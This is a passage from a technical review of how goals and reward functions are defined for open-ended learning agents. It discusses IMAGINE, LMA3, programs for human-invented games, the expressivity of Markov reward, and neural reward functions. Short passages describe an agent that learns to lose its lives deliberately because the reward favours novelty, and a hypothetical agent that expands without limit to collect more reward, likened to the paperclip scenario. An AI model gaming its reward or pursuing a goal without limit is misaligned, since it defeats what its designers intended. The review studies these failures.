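The agent can't tell beforehand which of these new goals is possible, so it tries both. Once it starts making up sentences, it draws half of its goals from them and half from the sentences it has heard.

Suppose the agent attempts "grow green tree". It has learned that animals grow when given either food or water, so at first it brings the tree each equally often. The tree grows only when it gets water, and the learned reward function gives a reward only when the tree grows. The agent gradually learns to bring water, even though nobody has told it that plants can grow or need water. For "grow red lamp", it carries food and water to the lamp, and nothing happens. Colas and colleagues compare this to a child who tries to feed a doll.

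### How much the new goals helped

To test the method, the researchers kept 64 of the 256 achievable goals out of the partner's descriptions. Of these, 44 involve growing plants or "living things". Another 12 combine familiar words in new ways, such as "grasp blue door" or "grasp any animal". The last eight contain the word "flower", which the partner never uses.

Averaged over ten training runs, agents that invented goals succeeded on the held-out goals 76% of the time, compared with 51% for agents that practised only the goals they had heard. On goals the partner had described, agents succeeded about 95% of the time.

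Much of the ability comes from the networks' generalisation, since the agent reaches 51% before it makes up any goals. The gain from made-up goals depends heavily on the agent learning to give plants water rather than food. Plants make up most of the held-out set, and an agent that chooses between food and water at random can't succeed with them more than about half the time. Practice with made-up goals lets it get past that limit.

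Several variants help to explain the result:

- **Random sentences.** Agents that practised random strings of known words did no better than agents that made up no goals, so the content of the new sentences matters.
- **Only possible goals.** An ideal generator that produced just the held-out goals gave no clear advantage over word swapping. Agents can evidently tolerate a fair number of impossible goals, although adding many more nonsense sentences removed the benefit.
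- **Half as many new goals.** Agents still improved, and they improved about equally on the plant goals that they had made up and on similar ones that they hadn't.
- **A simpler policy network.** When the policy processed the whole scene at once instead of object by object, success stayed at about 15%, with or without new goals.

The partner doesn't need to be there all the time, which matters if a person is to take over the role. Agents that made up goals did better with a partner that spoke only during the first tenth of the episodes than agents that couldn't make up goals did with a partner throughout.

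IMAGINE lets the agent invent goals it has never heard, but only from its designers' vocabulary. Swapping words in the complete set of training sentences produces 136 new ones. Of these, 56 are held-out goals and the other 80 are impossible or ungrammatical, like "grasp red blue thing". Every achievable goal the agent made up was therefore one the designers had already listed. It could never produce the eight goals about flowers, because it had never heard the word. Swapping words also can't make a sentence longer, so the supply of new sentences runs out.

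In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021), Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues credit IMAGINE with open-ended learning but rate its language learning as preliminary. By the stricter definition that Sigaud and colleagues proposed two years later, however, a source of 136 sentences can't be open-ended for any observer. Colas and colleagues restricted the language so that they could measure generalisation precisely, and they expected the word-swapping method to work with richer language too.

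### LMA3: a language model as the partner

IMAGINE's partner knew only about fifty words. Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, replaced it with ChatGPT, in the version of March 2023. Their agent, LMA3, acts in CookingWorld, a simulated kitchen that exists only as text. It reads descriptions of its surroundings and chooses from 143 possible commands, up to 25 in an episode. ChatGPT has three jobs:

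1. **Relabelling.** After each episode, it reads the transcript and lists up to ten things that the agent achieved, whatever the agent was trying to do.
2. **Proposing goals.** After the first 4,000 episodes, it also suggests harder goals. It splits each one into two to four sub-goals from a list of things the agent has already done.
3. **Judging.** It reads the transcript again and decides which of the goals the agent really reached.

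For example, ChatGPT proposed moving the yellow apple and the yellow potato into the kitchen cupboard, and split the task into picking up each item and putting it away.

The learning method is very simple. For each goal, the agent stores the shortest series of commands that has achieved it, and it chains these together for harder goals. This works because the kitchen is the same at the start of every episode. If someone moved the knife, many stored solutions would fail. The researchers accepted this limitation because they wanted to study where goals come from, and a better learning method would have needed many more calls to ChatGPT.

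LMA3 fills two of the gaps in XLand's goal space. First, ChatGPT judges the whole transcript, so a goal can depend on the past, such as bringing the onion to the counter after opening and closing the dishwasher. Second, goals can use words that the environment's designers never defined. The agent discovered goals such as "waste food" and "tidy up the kitchen by putting the knife in the cutlery drawer".

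In 10,000 episodes, the agent collected about 9,000 distinct goal descriptions. The number of distinct behaviours is smaller, because descriptions such as "grab" and "pick up" count separately. The researchers also wrote 69 goals that they didn't show to the agent. After training, an exact checking program searched the agent's stored solutions and found one for about 98% of these goals. The agent had often achieved a goal without ChatGPT mentioning it, so this figure measures what the agent had done, not what it could do on request.

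ChatGPT also made mistakes as a judge. The researchers compared its verdicts with human labels on 100 attempts and estimated that it rejected 9% of successes and accepted 9% of failures. False acceptances can do lasting damage because the agent keeps only the shortest solution to each goal. A short series of commands that doesn't work can then replace a longer one that does.

Colas and colleagues call LMA3's goal space "virtually unbounded" because it includes every goal that language can express. In practice, the harder goals that ChatGPT proposed were nearly all recipes with different ingredients. The researchers attribute this to the kitchen setting, which offers little else to do. When they replaced the 11 simple example goals in the prompt with 11 more elaborate ones, the agent's goals became clearly more varied. The designers no longer wrote a list of goals, but they still chose the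 world, the language model and the examples.

The method also depends on text. A language model can read a CookingWorld transcript directly, but a robot would need another system to put its behaviour into words. Some skills, such as fine finger movements, are hard to describe. Cost was another obstacle. One run of 10,000 episodes cost about $240, and the researchers estimated that the million or so episodes needed for a more capable agent would cost about $22,400 at 2023 prices.

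### Newer agents and the designer's vocabulary

Autotelic agents from 2025 and 2026 mostly go beyond the designer's list as LMA3 does, by using a language model's vocabulary. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), an agent writes its own tasks in plain language and then attempts them. The stated aim is an agent with a bounded program whose behaviour appears unbounded. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) notes that this agent proposes tasks because a step in its program tells it to, and that the evidence about its behaviour is qualitative.

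Other recent work focuses on how agents choose goals. In *MAGELLAN* (2025), a language-model agent predicts its own progress to decide what to practise within a large space of goals. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) trains a generator to propose goals that are hard but achievable, judging difficulty by how well the agent does after it has had time to adapt. Choosing goals better makes practice more efficient but doesn't by itself add new kinds of goals.

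Two systems from 2026 expand a vocabulary during training. In *CODE-SHARP* (2026), each new skill is a small program that checks whether the agent has succeeded and can call earlier skills first as preparation. A language model selects the most valuable proposals and is told to base every judgement on the environment's source code. The objects and rules in that code still limit what new skills can be about.

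In *InSight* (2026), a model that handles images and text plans a robot's task and flags any movement the robot hasn't learned. One robot trained to pick up and place objects failed all five attempts at a twisting movement. The system collects attempts at the missing movement that the same kind of model judges successful, and retrains the robot on them. This is also a step towards replacing LMA3's text transcripts. The robot gains new movements for carrying out its tasks, but the tasks still come from outside.

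Methods without language have also moved back towards human guidance. *COLLIE* (2026) describes recent successors to DIAYN that use prior knowledge or human preferences to avoid unnecessary exploration. *Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation* (2026) reports that methods that learn skills without such help, and organise them by the travel time between states, tend to work poorly in unfamiliar layouts. *SoK* (2026), a survey of skills in language-model agents, finds that fully autonomous skill discovery is still rare and that most systems need some human guidance to define progress.

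Dependence on human language may be partly an advantage. Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues argue that an agent that learns alone can't be expected to discover the goals people care about, because people get most of those goals from one another. DIAYN's robots found many ways to move, but nothing in their reward favoured walking over falling.

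## Goals that people invent, written as programs

XLand and IMAGINE started with an agent and gave it goals that it could handle. *Goals as reward-producing programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025) instead started with people, collecting games they make up to amuse themselves and examining what it takes to write a reward function for each one.

### Ninety-eight games for one bedroom

The researchers set up a simulated child's bedroom containing balls, blocks, a bin, furniture and small objects such as mugs and pencils. They contacted 192 people online, of whom 114 finished the experiment. Each participant explored the room and then described a game in their own words, with separate boxes for preparation, play and scoring. The game had to be for one player, use only what was in the room and have a scoring system. Participants could try out their game and revise it. The researchers dropped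 duplicates, unclear games, games that broke the rules and two that were too complex to model, leaving 98 games.

Many of the games involved throwing balls or stacking blocks. In one, the player throws a ball against a wall and catches it. In another, the player builds towers from five kinds of block in a fixed order and scores 10 points for each tower. People relied on common sense about objects without being prompted to, and none of their games had the player stack balls or throw the laptop.

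Davidson and colleagues translated every game by hand into a small programming language. They started from an existing language for planning problems and extended it whenever a game contained something it could not express.

### A throwing game in code

Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) define the language in full in the preprint *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*. Every program has *preferences*, which describe what the player should do, and a *scoring* rule. A program can also have a setup and a condition that ends the game.

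Preferences use about 25 predicates, such as "the agent holds x", "x is in motion" and "x is in y". These resemble XLand's predicates, but the language also has operators that place them in time:

- **once(p):** p is true in a single state.
- **hold(p):** p is true in every state until the next condition takes over.
- **hold-while(p, q):** p stays true, and q becomes true at some point in the meantime.
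- **then:** the listed conditions follow one another without a gap.
- **at-end(p):** p is true when the game ends.

Here is an invented game in the participants' style, in simplified notation. The player stands on the rug, uses its edge as the throwing line, and gets ten throws. Each ball that lands in the bin earns 5 points, and each miss loses 1 point.

```
SETUP
  the bin is near the wall, and stays there    <- throughout

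PREFERENCE throw
  once:  player holds ball
  then hold:  ball is moving, not held         <- order
  then once:  ball is at rest

PREFERENCE hit
  once:  player holds ball, on the rug
  then hold:  ball is moving, not held,
              player is on the rug             <- throughout
  then once:  ball is at rest, in the bin      <- order

END
  when count(throw) = 10                       <- counting

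SCORE
  5 × count(hit)
    - (count(throw) - count(hit))              <- scoring
```

Suppose four of the ten balls land in the bin, but the player steps off the rug during one of those throws. The program counts three hits and seven misses, so the score is 15 − 7 = 8.

A predicate about the current state could not express the parts marked with arrows. A ball at rest in the bin looks the same whether the player threw it or walked over and dropped it, so the order of events matters. The final state also doesn't show whether the player stayed on the rug while the ball was in the air. If the player scores, takes the ball out and scores again, the bin still holds only one ball, so the program has to keep count.

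The program also scores each completed throw only once. A reward in XLand's style would give 1 point for every step on which the ball is in the bin, so a player could drop a ball in at the start and collect points for the rest of the game.

### How a reward function can remember

Davidson and colleagues compute a score by running the program on a recording of someone playing. Their interpreter turns the program into a *reward machine*, which has a few numbered stages and moves from one to the next as events occur. Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed reward machines in 2018.

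For "hit", the machine stays at stage 0 until the player stands on the rug holding a ball, then moves to stage 1. When the ball leaves the player's hand, it moves to stage 2. If the ball comes to rest in the bin, the machine adds one to the count and returns to stage 0. If the player steps off the rug first, it returns to stage 0 without adding anything.

The grid agent's missing goal, "visit every cell once", requires memory, which a reward machine supplies. The bedroom language has an operator that counts a preference once for each different object that satisfies it. If the language had a predicate for "the agent is in cell x", a designer could use this operator to give one point for each cell visited. People set themselves similar goals. Gareth Wild, for example, set out to park in every space of a supermarket car park (Davidson et al.).

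The interpreter still needs memory to store which cells it has counted. But the designer no longer has to foresee the goal, as long as the language contains the right predicates and operators. Operators for time and counting also separate histories that end in the same state, so they add new distinctions, unlike XLand's longer formulas.

The language allows infinitely many programs, but its fixed vocabulary still limits which goals they can express. The 98 games also seem not to have covered everything people would want to express. Davidson and colleagues counted 126 different building blocks, each consisting of a time operator and the predicates inside it. The five most common made up nearly half of all uses, while 63 appeared only once. Those 63 account for about 12% of all uses, which is a rough estimate of the chance that the next building block will be new. Many new blocks would only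 recombine familiar predicates, but some might need a predicate that the language lacks.

A program can also run without errors and still fail to capture what the participant meant. To check for this, the researchers ran each program on recordings of the participant playing their own game. Of the 98 participants, 86 satisfied at least one part of their program and 56 satisfied every part. The others may have failed at their own game or not tried hard, or the translation may have been wrong.

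### Generating games that resemble people's

A goal space is of little use without a way to pick goals worth having. Davidson and colleagues drew about 6.1 million programs at random from their grammar, using each rule as often as it occurred in people's games. Only 11 passed a basic coherence test, which checks, for example, that every preference in the game affects the score or the ending.

Their generator therefore starts by learning to recognise a human-like game. It describes each game g by 89 numbers, φ(g), such as the program's size, whether it contains redundant conditions, and how many of its conditions some participant had satisfied during play. The game's *fitness* is a weighted sum of these numbers:

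f(g) = θ · φ(g)

To learn the weights θ, the researchers made 1,024 damaged copies of every human game by deleting part of the program and growing a random replacement. Training adjusts θ to increase the real game's share of the total when it competes with K damaged games:

e^f(real) / [ e^f(real) + e^f(damaged₁) + … + e^f(damaged_K) ]

When a real game is compared with one damaged game and its fitness is higher by 2, its share is e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. Increasing an already large lead changes the share very little, so training concentrates on the damaged games that are hard to tell from real ones.

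A search for the fittest programs alone might return 2,000 versions of the same throwing game. To prevent this, the generator uses a method called MAP-Elites, which keeps an archive of 2,000 cells. A game's cell depends on how many of its preferences match each of nine typical patterns (several kinds of throwing, stacking, sorting and so on), how many preferences it has in all, and whether it has a setup. The search begins with random programs, not human ones, and repeats three steps:

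1. Pick a game from the archive at random.
2. Change it, for instance by regrowing one part or swapping in a part of another game.
3. Put the new game in its cell if the cell is empty or the new game is fitter than the one already there.

The search filled all 2,000 cells of the archive. The participants' 98 games fall into only 47 of them, so the other 1,953 hold types of games that no participant proposed.

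The researchers then asked 100 other people to rate games without knowing where they came from. These are some of the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Quality | People's games | Generated games in the same cells | Generated games in other cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |

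People's games and generated games from the same cells did not differ significantly on any of the seven qualities that raters judged. The generated games weren't simply copies. For half of the pairs that the researchers compared, no more than about 18% of the relevant recordings of play satisfied parts of both games. Raters found games from the other cells clearly less understandable, less fun and less human-like. In one of these, the player is supposed to throw golf balls into the bin but loses four points for every ball that lands there.

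The tie is less impressive because raters often disagreed with one another, and even people's own games scored below the midpoint for being human-like. One reason may be that the raters read descriptions GPT-4 had written from the programs instead of the participants' own wording.

The generator also did worst in the cells that people had left empty, where new goals would be most useful. Among the games tested, those with higher fitness tended to be rated less creative. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the fitness measure favours the most typical games.

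They also didn't train an agent on any of these games, so the study doesn't show that an agent could learn from them. They hope others will train agents on goals of this kind, which might help the agents adapt to new situations.

### Goals that learning agents still lacked

In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and their co-authors had already compared the goals of learning agents with those of people and listed four things that were largely missing from the agents' goals.

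*Goals extended over time* include jumping twice, shaking a ball, and fetching the ball that was beside the sofa yesterday. The bedroom programs handle the first two well, given suitable predicates, but the third requires a memory of what happened before the game began.

*Goals about one's own knowledge* are harder to turn into a reward. Someone might decide to learn about knitting in order to make a friend a pullover. A program can check whether the pullover exists, but its input is a record of states and actions, which doesn't directly show what the learner knows. A test could provide an indirect measure. In research on "embodied question answering", for example, an agent has to explore an environment, such as a building, to answer a question. This works because whoever set the question can check the answer, but an agent that asks its own questions may have nobody to check its answers.

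An example of *optimisation under self-chosen constraints* is walking as fast as possible while using only half of one's motors. The bedroom language can express much of this, such as a game where the player tries to score as many points as possible in 30 seconds without leaving the rug. The agent would also have to choose the constraints itself and make them harder as it improves.

No single reward function could enable a learner to move between kinds of goal, because that depends on how the learner develops. Colas and colleagues imagine an agent that starts with simple movements, moves on to goals given as images, and later takes up abstract goals in language, reusing its skills at each stage. They leave open how an agent could transfer what it learns between these different goal spaces.

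### What people want, according to psychologists

Games in a bedroom are a narrow sample of human goals, and psychologists have much broader lists. William McDougall listed 13 instincts in the 1930s, and Henry Murray soon proposed 44 "variables of personality". In 2001, Chulef, Read and Walsh drew 135 motives from earlier research and asked people to sort them into groups of similar ones.

In *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives*, Talevich, Read and colleagues (2017) set out to fill the gaps in that list, which had included very few things that people try to avoid, such as rejection or anxiety, and had relied on a small sample of people. To find the missing motives, they drew on recent theories and on an earlier study in which people guessed the motives of someone with a given personality trait. The new list has 161 motives.

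They then had 489 US residents sort all 161 motives by similarity on a computer, which took about 45 minutes. Rating all 12,880 pairs would have taken each person about 11 hours at three seconds per pair. The researchers counted how many people had put each pair of motives in the same group, and a clustering program used these counts to merge the motives into larger and larger groups. The top level has three groups: meaning, communion (roughly, relations with others) and agency. A lower level has nine, including family, health and morality, and the most detailed level has 44.

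This list is far broader than the bedroom games, nearly all of which would fit under a single entry about recreation and hobbies. But it contains only descriptions of goals, such as "having close friends", and no reward functions. The sorting shows that people group this goal with "making friends" and "having others to rely on", but not how to tell whether someone has achieved it.

Asking people how much each motive matters to them, as other psychologists have done, would not fill this gap. Suppose a designer wanted a reward of the form

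R = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w₁₆₁m₁₆₁

where mᵢ measures how well motive i is satisfied and wᵢ is its importance. A survey could provide the weights, but every m would still be missing.

Some of the motives also conflict, such as "to do things quickly" and "to take as long as necessary and not hurry". The list includes revenge and procrastination as well. A goal space that covered all human motives would contain many goals that nobody should want to give an agent.

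We also can't tell from the lists whether they are complete. Psychologists have not agreed on which motives exist or how many, according to *Psychometric Analysis of a Postulated Set of Evolved Human Motives* (Aunger, Foster and Curtis, 2021). Aunger and colleagues had used evolutionary theory to propose just 15, and they found evidence for 14 of them in a survey of 500 people in the UK. Their count is lower than 161 partly because one broad motive can cover many specific ones.

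### From bedroom games to friendship

The bedroom study is good evidence that people's goals often involve order, counting and conditions that must hold throughout. It is weaker evidence that human goals in general can be written as programs, because the experiment favoured goals that can. Participants had to include a scoring system, and the researchers left out games that required too much interpretation. Davidson and colleagues reply that any goal can have a score, since one can award a point for achieving it. That is true, but someone still has to decide when the player has achieved it.

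A follow-up, *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, has much the same limit. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) collected 394 goals for a two-dimensional ball-launching game and required each goal to be objectively measurable and reasonably achievable. Participants often added small bonuses to a main objective, such as 10 points for landing the ball in a basket and 2 for each box broken on the way.

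The follow-up does make the programs easier to produce. A language model wrote the first draft of each one, and the researchers checked it against the scores participants had given their own shots. The researchers also used the programs to guess a person's goal from their behaviour. With 100 levels of power and 360 angles, there are only 36,000 possible shots, so a computer can score all of them under every candidate goal. The method then picks the goal that makes the person's actual shots most likely. An agent could get a reward function this way by watching someone, but only if the right goal is already among the candidates.

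Davidson and colleagues expect their approach to extend to multiplayer games such as tag, and to practical goals such as finding the light switch in a rented flat without bumping into anything. Both would need new predicates, but people would mostly agree on what counts as success. They are less sure about a goal like doing well in school. One suggestion is to represent it by several programs, each with a probability, perhaps 50% for one that checks grades, 30% for one that checks what the pupil can do a year later, and 20% for one that asks the teachers. This would help if the uncertainty is about which of these standards the person has in mind, but not if none of the programs is right.

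Friendship is even harder to write as a program. A program could count the evenings that two people spend together, but it would give a high score to colleagues who work the same night shift. It could instead ask both people whether they are friends, but they might disagree, and the reward would come from their judgement rather than from the code. Mathematical work on what rewards can express in principle will not settle what makes someone a good friend. Davidson and Gureckis (2024), in *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, question whether every goal should be reduced directly to a reward function.

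Work raises a similar problem, and what counts as a good job can also change over time. Talevich and colleagues list "having a good job" separately from making a lot of money, succeeding in one's occupation and having work one really likes, but someone could judge a job by any of these. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) notes that human goals depend on context and change over time. Someone who wants a promotion at 30 may want shorter hours at 40, and a program written for them at 30 would still reward promotions.

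## Spaces that contain every reward function or every computable task

Every goal space so far has left something out because somebody chose its vocabulary. One alternative is to choose no vocabulary and include every reward function. The space would then contain a reward for anything a person might want.

A space that contains every reward function covers every goal only if every goal has a reward function. Many researchers assume so, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, stated the assumption as the *reward hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that anything we mean by a goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time.

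### A goal that no Markov reward can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) tests the hypothesis for rewards that depend only on the current step. In the paper's setup, a designer, Alice, knows which policies she would accept from a learner, Bob, but can influence him only by choosing a reward function. Under the looser of the paper's two criteria, the function expresses her goal if every acceptable policy earns a higher total reward than every unacceptable one.

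Suppose a robot moves back and forth between rooms A and B, whatever it does. In each room it pushes a lever left or right, and the goal is to take the same action in both. Write a_L for the reward for pushing left in room A, b_R for pushing right in room B, and so on. One round trip then earns:

- **Left, left (acceptable):** a_L + b_L
- **Right, right (acceptable):** a_R + b_R
- **Left, right (unacceptable):** a_L + b_R
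- **Right, left (unacceptable):** a_R + b_L

The two acceptable policies together earn a_L + a_R + b_L + b_R, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable policy earned more than each unacceptable one, the acceptable pair's total would be larger, so no Markov reward can express the goal. Discounting changes how much each room's reward counts, but the two totals stay equal.

Alice could give Bob a reward of 1 for each push to the left, and he would learn "left, left", which she accepts. But this reward ranks "right, right" last. If the lever in room A jams and only moves right, Bob will get more reward by pushing left in room B, which she didn't want.

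Abel and colleagues use the opposite case, in which the two actions must differ. They also give a grid version, in which the agent must always move in the same direction but can choose any of the four. No Markov reward ranks the four policies that do this above all the others.

Goals that no reward function can express aren't rare. The researchers drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and found inexpressible sets in nearly every setting they tried. Fewer sets were expressible when the acceptable policies differed more from one another, though this trend may depend on the environments they chose.

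For any finite environment, however, a fast algorithm can find a suitable reward function or show that none exists. It calculates how often each acceptable policy visits each state, then looks for rewards that make these policies score higher than any policy that differs from one of them by a single action. The result holds only for the environment it was computed for. Some goals have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single function that works in all of them, which is a problem for an agent meant to keep encountering new environments.

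### Adding memory, and what it costs

A reward function can express the robot's goal once the state includes the robot's previous action. In room B, the state is either "in B after pushing left" or "in B after pushing right", so the function can give a reward of 1 for repeating the action.

The reward machines used for the bedroom games generalise this remedy. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes them as summaries of the history that matters for reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that should make coffee only when someone has asked for it. Without a memory of the request, the robot may learn to make coffee always or never. The paper's algorithms let an agent infer what it needs to remember by comparing attempts that earned a reward with attempts that didn't, so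 the designer doesn't have to specify it, though someone still has to provide the rewards.

Rewards that depend on history multiply the number of states. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces* (2017) gives each such reward its own small machine, and a state of the enlarged problem combines a state of the original with a stage of every machine. With ten goals that each need a three-stage machine, the 100-cell grid grows to 100 × 3¹⁰, or about 5.9 million, states. An agent that pursues one goal at a time could run only that goal's machine and would need just 300 states. But to detect that a failed attempt achieved one of the other nine goals, it must run their machines too.

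No fixed set of machines can cover all history-dependent goals, because some goal will always depend on a detail that the machines don't record. The agent would have to remember its entire history. Twenty moves in the grid already allow 4²⁰ action sequences, about a trillion. Abel and colleagues give this growth as one reason for studying Markov rewards.

### Five conditions for a single reward

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives five conditions, or axioms, that a goal must meet for a Markov reward to express it. The paper treats a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. Since actions can have uncertain results, the preferences also cover lotteries between histories. The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

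1. **Completeness.** Given any two options, the goal either ranks one higher or treats them as equally good.
2. **Transitivity.** The preferences don't go round in a circle. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea breaks this axiom.
3. **Independence.** Anyone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate.
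4. **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step t in front of two futures multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1. The step can make the choice between the futures matter less, but it can't reverse it.

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a reward function r and a discount γ for which the value u of a history obeys

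u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

and the goal always prefers the option with the higher expected value. This is the discounted return from the grid example, except that the discount can vary from step to step. They also give an efficient algorithm for constructing the reward function from the preferences.

The robot with the levers violates the fifth axiom because it should prefer to push the same way in room B as it did in room A. Changing its first push therefore reverses its preference in room B, and no factor between 0 and 1 can reverse a preference.

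A goal that violates this axiom can still be expressed as a reward if the agent has memory, because the first four axioms guarantee a reward that depends on the whole history. That reward is the change in value at each step. Some cautious goals work this way. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 points at random and can then choose to take 0 or 1 more. If it dislikes unpredictable totals strongly enough, its best plan is to take 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so that the total is always 1. A Markov reward can express this plan if the agent remembers the first result.

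Breaking any of the first four axioms is more serious, since memory doesn't help. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that completeness excludes values that people can't compare. Someone may be unable to rank a just act against a merciful one, yet deny that they are equally good. A reward function has to give each act a number, so it must rank one above the other or treat them as equal.

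The paper also notes that independence rules out some attitudes to risk, citing an example by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people would rather have $1 million for certain than a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them would also rather have a 10% chance of $5 million than an 11% chance of $1 million. This violates the independence axiom, because the second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options.

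Limits on averages can break independence too. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as possible while using no more than 10 units of energy a day on average. Plan A earns 100 and uses 10 units. Plan B earns 200 but uses 12, so the company prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss each morning decides whether the taxi follows the plan or stays parked. On average, plan A then earns 50 and uses 5 units, and plan B earns 100 and uses 6. Both are within the limit, so the company prefers B.

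A rule that puts safety absolutely first violates continuity. Let A be a fast, safe journey, B a slow, safe one and C a crash. A for certain is better than B, but any lottery between A and C with a chance of C is worse than B, so no such lottery is exactly as good as B. Few people follow this rule strictly, since anyone who takes a taxi to save ten minutes accepts a small extra chance of a crash.

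These cases matter more if they reflect people's goals than if they are mistakes. Bowling and colleagues reply to evidence of human irrationality that having a goal is different from how one behaves while pursuing it. This is a reasonable account of people who misjudge the odds in Allais's example, but less so of people who understand the odds and still want the certain million. It also doesn't explain away incomparable values, which may remain after any amount of reflection.

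*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the theorem but argues that open-ended evolution is goal-directed in a way the reward hypothesis was never meant to capture.

### Is one number enough?

Some critics object to representing reward as a single number. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in *Reward is Enough* that maximising a single reward could produce every ability we associate with intelligence. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that an agent should receive several rewards at once, one for each thing that matters, and keep them separate.

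Part of their argument is about trade-offs. Suppose an animal has three plans for the day. One brings 10 units of food and no water, another brings 10 units of water and no food, and the third brings 4 of each. A designer who combines food and water into one reward, with weight w on food and 1 − w on water, gives the plans scores of 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two always scores at least 5, so no choice of w makes the balanced plan the best, even if it is the only one that keeps the animal alive.

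This is a good objection to weighted sums, but a single number can still express the preference. If the agent receives a reward at sunset equal to the smaller of the two amounts, the plans score 0, 0 and 4. The agent only needs to remember what it has collected.

Vamplew and colleagues also point out that priorities change. An agent that receives only a combined reward can't tell how much of it came from food, so it has little information to help it adapt if water suddenly matters more. An agent that learns about each reward separately can adapt almost at once, which is an advantage if it learns throughout its life. This is an argument against giving an agent one permanent reward function, but a weaker argument against a goal space, which already provides different reward functions at different times.

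Vamplew and colleagues also worry about safety. *Reward is Enough* describes an agent that earns a point for each round pebble and ends up inventing technologies and founding a company to collect more. They compare it to the thought experiment about a machine that consumes everything to make paperclips. A designer could subtract points for harm, but they think it is usually easier to state several objectives than to find one number that captures them all. An agent with separate objectives could also notice when it is unsure how to balance them and ask a person.

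Several rewards together can express goals that a single reward cannot. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), a suitable set of Markov rewards can characterise any collection of fixed policies, which would include the robot's "same action in both rooms". Bowling and colleagues reply that the extra goals always break at least one of their axioms. The two sides agree about the mathematics but disagree about whether a sensible goal has to obey the axioms.

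*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats rewards as one of many languages for goals, and compares these languages by what they can express and how easy they are to compute with. Markov rewards express less than most of the alternatives, but they suit standard algorithms very well. Abel and Ho also point out that a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself, because only the resulting order of preference matters. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the goal unchanged. A space of all reward functions therefore contains each of its goals infinitely many times, but still leaves some goals out.

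### Reward functions stored in neural networks

These limits leave a very large space, and some researchers have tried to use all of it. In *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions*, Meier and Mujika (2022) represent each reward function as a neural network that takes an observation o and returns a number R(o). They argue that this can encode any task if the input is suitable, since a large enough network can approximate practically any function. A network that receives only the current position, for example, can't reward an agent for having visited every cell.

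Their method never draws a network at random. It changes the reward a little at a time:

1. Train a policy on the current reward network.
2. Run the policy for a fixed number of steps and label the states it visits as negative examples.
3. Continue with random actions for a while and label the states this reaches as positive examples.
4. Retrain the reward network to return a for the positive examples and −a for the negative ones, including those from all earlier rounds.
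5. Go back to step 1 with the new reward.

The retraining in step 4 minimises the sum of three averages:

average of (R(o) − a)² over the positive examples
\+ average of (R(o) + a)² over the latest negative examples
\+ average of (R(o) + a)² over all stored negative examples

Each new goal is therefore slightly beyond what the agent can already do. The new policy starts with most of the old policy's network and with its estimates of how promising each state is. The old policy also controls the agent for the first part of each training attempt.

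Meier and Mujika tested this in a maze of 32 by 32 cells with a danger zone that can send an agent back to the start. An agent moving at random would need about 7 × 10²⁷ attempts to reach the far corner. Their agent reached it after about 40 rounds. When they removed any one of the three kinds of head start, agents got stuck after an average of 19 to 29 of the 40 reward functions.

Simulated robots learned to do front flips, run in many directions and hop on one leg. After 50 rounds with a humanoid robot, the researchers picked the skill that scored best on the usual reward for running forwards. An ordinary agent trained directly on that reward needed about 55 million steps to match it. Each of the 50 skills had taken 20 million steps, so the full set took a billion. Training directly on the reward is far more efficient for someone who only wants the robot to run, but the longer process also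 produces 49 other skills.

Such a method can go wrong, as it did in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent has to explore a series of rooms with only a few lives. The first thing it learned was to lose them all. Random play loses lives easily, and a screen with fewer lives is a new kind of screen, so these screens became positive examples. The agent then spent the first 100 to 200 steps of each attempt losing its lives. Meier and Mujika solved this by cropping the life counter out of the picture. After learning a few hundred skills, the agent could take a key, open a door and reach a fourth room.

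The training process produced the reward functions, but a person had to decide that the number of lives should not count as an achievement. The method does not distinguish losing a life from finding a key, since both lead to unfamiliar screens. Meier and Mujika also note that an agent could learn hundreds of different skills without leaving the first room.

### PowerPlay: the simplest task not yet solved

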